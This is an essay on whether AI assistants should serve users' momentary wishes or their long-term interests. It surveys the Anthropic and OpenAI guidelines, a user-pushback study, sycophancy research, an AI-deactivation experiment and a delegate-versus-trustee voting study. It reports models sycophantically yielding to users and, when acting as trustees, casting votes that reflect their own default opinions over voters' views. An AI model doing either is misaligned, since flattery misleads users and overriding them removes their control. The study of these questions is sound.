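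By these rules, Claude should probably tell the woman what her 20,000 could be worth at 65 and then help with the papers if she still wants them. The test of reflection is harder to apply to her, because she might endorse the decision after a week's thought at 30 and reject it at 65. Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", has the same problem. For such cases, Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on what people already know about being good for one another, such as that flattery and isolation do harm and that moralising is disrespectful. It offers no formula, and it admits that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

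OpenAI publishes its rules for models as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts more emphasis on whose instructions a model should follow. A few hard rules override everything else, mostly to prevent serious harm. Developers and users can change the defaults that rank below these rules. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

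That argument is about the good of society, but OpenAI takes a similar position on a user's own projects. Under its rules, the model should help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking them to justify the company ethically. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that standard requires someone to judge which time spent with an assistant benefits the user.

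The Model Spec lists minimizing irreversible actions among the considerations for assistants that act on a user's behalf. A pension withdrawal is hard to reverse, so an assistant would have a reason to check with the woman before submitting her forms, whatever it thought of her plan. This protects her later self a little without anyone having to decide what that self would want.

Both companies describe these rules as intentions. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to them, and OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour that its models may take up to three months to show.

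### When the user pushes back

Researchers can test a model by giving it a user whose wishes conflict with her goal. For *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) wrote 250 such scenarios with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In one, a person wants to get fit without injury but strongly prefers extreme workouts to gradual progress.

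In the longest test, one copy of the model Qwen3 235B argued for the goal while another copy, playing the user, objected ten times. The defending copy could keep its position or reconsider. After each round, a third model judged whether the answer still served the goal. With each round, the odds that the answer instead served the momentary preference rose by about 40%. Giving the defender a profile of the user made no significant difference, but the defender gave way more often when the user's objections drew on invented personal experience.

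An assistant can give way and still be a good adviser. A person who objects ten times may have changed her mind, or may never have cared much about the goal. Kelley and Riedl exclude this by stipulating in each scenario that the user really wants the goal, but a real assistant has to judge that from her messages alone. Their test also assumes that the planner is right and the doer is wrong, an assumption Cowen and Schelling gave reasons to doubt. The test is still useful, because a model that abandons good advice merely because a user keeps complaining is not respecting her considered judgement either. But the users were simulated, and the ten-round test used only one model.

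Information about a user can also make a model more likely to disagree with her when it gives advice, but more compliant in a debate. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 personal questions from online forums, with and without a profile of the person asking. A judging model compared each pair of answers and rated the one written with a profile more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of how the person had framed her problem in only 27%. In debates, a profile made models more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs.

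### Approval now and outcomes later

The most direct way to show that momentary approval is misleading would be to have the same people rate an answer twice, once when they get it and again after living with the result. Most of the evidence is less direct, and some studies measure people's interests while others measure their moods or regrets.

Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) on *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or endorsing their plans without good reason. It found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the assistant. Denton and colleagues add that people saw themselves as less responsible for a conflict and were less willing to repair the relationship. These are judgements and intentions, not moods or regrets. They bear on a user's interests only if repairing the relationship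 would be good for her, which is often but not always true.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that people readily follow personal advice from an assistant but that their well-being does not improve. Well-being is a more relevant measure for the argument, since it is at least part of a person's interests. But a lack of improvement does not show that the advice harmed anyone or that anyone regretted it, because good advice about a small matter may leave a person no happier than before.

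A person also has an interest in keeping her skills, and she can lose them without feeling any worse. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) in which AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. If the specialists had rated the system after each task, their ratings might have reflected only the time saved.

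In another experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, about 84% of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked access, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

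| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without assistants, compared with one day | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 standard deviations lower | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban | 0.16 lower | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 higher | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent working | No significant difference | 0.58 |
| Emotional state two weeks after the ban | No significant difference | 0.29 |
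| Broader well-being two weeks after the ban | No significant difference | 0.32 |

Some people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. This suggests that each useful answer from an assistant may save a little time but also replace a conversation. The lost conversations could add up, and ratings of individual answers would not measure that loss.

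The effects on loneliness are small, however, and participants knew which group they were in. All participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have valued it less than other users do. In the main study, 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this.

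The experiment found no change in mood. It also measured loneliness and well-being, which are part of people's interests, but not whether people regretted their earlier conversations. The 14-day group reported using assistants less afterwards than the one-day group did, which might mean they had come to prefer using them less. But the difference was not significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records.

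Together, these findings make it plausible that an assistant can satisfy people with each answer while gradually making their lives worse in some respects. They don't show how often this happens, or that people would look back and agree that their lives had become worse.

### Delegates and trustees

If ratings are a poor guide, a model might instead estimate a person's long-term interests and act on those. Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for elected representatives. A *delegate* votes as her constituents would, while a *trustee* votes for what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship to the voters of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

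In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both delegates and trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on proposals on each person's behalf. Some proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

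As a delegate, the model predicted from the biography how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes vote would be for her in each five-year period over the next 30 years, and did the same for a no vote. The researchers then added up the scores for each vote:

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ the score for the next five, and so on. If *α* is 1, all periods count equally, and lower values give distant periods less weight. The trustee chose the vote with the higher total. In another version, the model gave each vote one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each.

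An example with invented scores shows how the choice of *α* can decide the vote.

| Vote | Years 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | Total if *α* = 0.5 | Total if *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 88 | 315 |
| No | 60 | 58 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 113 | 308 |

The trustee votes no if it discounts the future steeply and yes otherwise. The model supplies all twelve scores, so its own opinions can affect the result at any *α*, even though the formula looks impartial.

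To look for such an effect, Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether the proposal would benefit society. They called this answer the model's default. The next table shows how often votes on contested proposals matched the default. The figures for groups of voters are averages over the four models.

| Model or group of voters | Match as delegate | Match as long-term trustee |
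|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models cast votes that matched their own default views more often when they were supposed to serve the voter's long-term interests. The change was largest for Republicans, whose views differed most from those defaults. On immigration, for example, average support for an increase rose from 59% to 92%.

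On subjects where experts agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trusteeship. But the models' defaults matched the experts' position on all five subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees followed the evidence or followed defaults that happened to be right.

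Someone could object that a match with the default does not prove bias. If a policy would be good for nearly everyone in the long run, an honest trustee would often vote for it whatever the voter thought. People's interests may also be more alike than their opinions, since almost everyone needs health and an income. The models matched their defaults 73 percentage points more often for Democrats than for Republicans when acting as delegates, but only 24 points more often when acting as trustees. The smaller gap might be reasonable for a vote on pensions, but it is harder to defend for a vote on abortion, where a person's convictions may be a large part of what is at stake for her.

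The result matters to anyone who would let a model represent a person's later self. Nobody can ask the woman of 65 what she values, so the model has to guess, and it may present its own default view of the year abroad as hers. AI-generated future selves carry the same risk. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the developers would have given the assistant a privileged self without deciding to, and perhaps without knowing which one. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trusteeship could concentrate power in model providers, and they think users should know when a model is acting as a trustee.

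The results are dated, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and OpenAI has released several newer models since. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. Newer models might be better at keeping their opinions out of such estimates, but size alone did not help in this experiment. On contested issues, each company's larger model differed more between the two roles than its smaller one did.

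### Training for a later verdict

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode, which would not replace the ordinary assistant. They could ask for a *concierge* that does what they say, a *collaborator* that thinks the matter through with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. A coach would briefly explain any disagreement, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

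They suggest three ways to train such a mode. The least demanding is to reward features of a single answer that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole series of conversations by their results and prefer those that leave people with less regret. Developers could collect some of this information by asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks later.

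One objection is that such a mode would be paternalistic, because someone has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to leave. They accept that some paternalism would remain, since a company can still steer people through default settings and labels. They want auditors to examine those choices.

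A coach mode can only advise people, which is a good answer to the charge that it would overrule them. The comparison of the assistant to a parent who refuses a child sweets weakens this answer, because a parent has authority over a child that no assistant has over an adult. The comparisons with a therapist and a mentor fit better, since a client can leave either one. But the freedom to leave also limits what the mode can do. A user could switch from coach to concierge when she most needs a coach, and people who never think about their later selves may not choose a coach at all.

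Regret is also an imperfect target. A person who reports no regret after a month may simply have become attached to what she chose, as Harman warned. If the assistant helped change her values, it has also influenced the self who judges it. Training on later ratings therefore replaces the earlier self's judgment with that of a later self, who may be better informed but is not impartial.

Denton and colleagues want developers to treat immediate usefulness and long-term well-being as separate aims and to work out when they conflict, without replacing people's preferences with a single idea of what is good for them. To address the worry about paternalism, they say developers should state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values. People could then criticise the choice, though someone would still have to make it. They also point out that a longer horizon is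 not always more humane. When companies that recommend videos and posts moved beyond counting clicks, many began measuring how long people kept using the service, which can reward addiction as well as satisfaction.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. They share the concern about paternalism and respond that individuals and communities should define flourishing for themselves. Some people may want a system that follows instructions, while others may ask for one that holds them to their higher goals. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with goals that somebody else imposes.

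The user's consent meets the objection as long as she still wants what she asked for. It does not settle what the system should do when her goals change, which was the difficulty with the young Russian's promise. The system could ask her again from time to time, but, like Bob's assistant, it may already have influenced her answer.

These proposals are more convincing for decisions whose results appear within weeks than for those that take decades. A developer can ask a user next month whether she is glad she sent an angry letter. But someone who was 30 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will not be 65 until 2057. Until then, developers can ask people who are 65 now how their pension decisions look in old age. Those people could describe living on a small pension, but they could not say whether a particular user would think a year abroad was worth having one.
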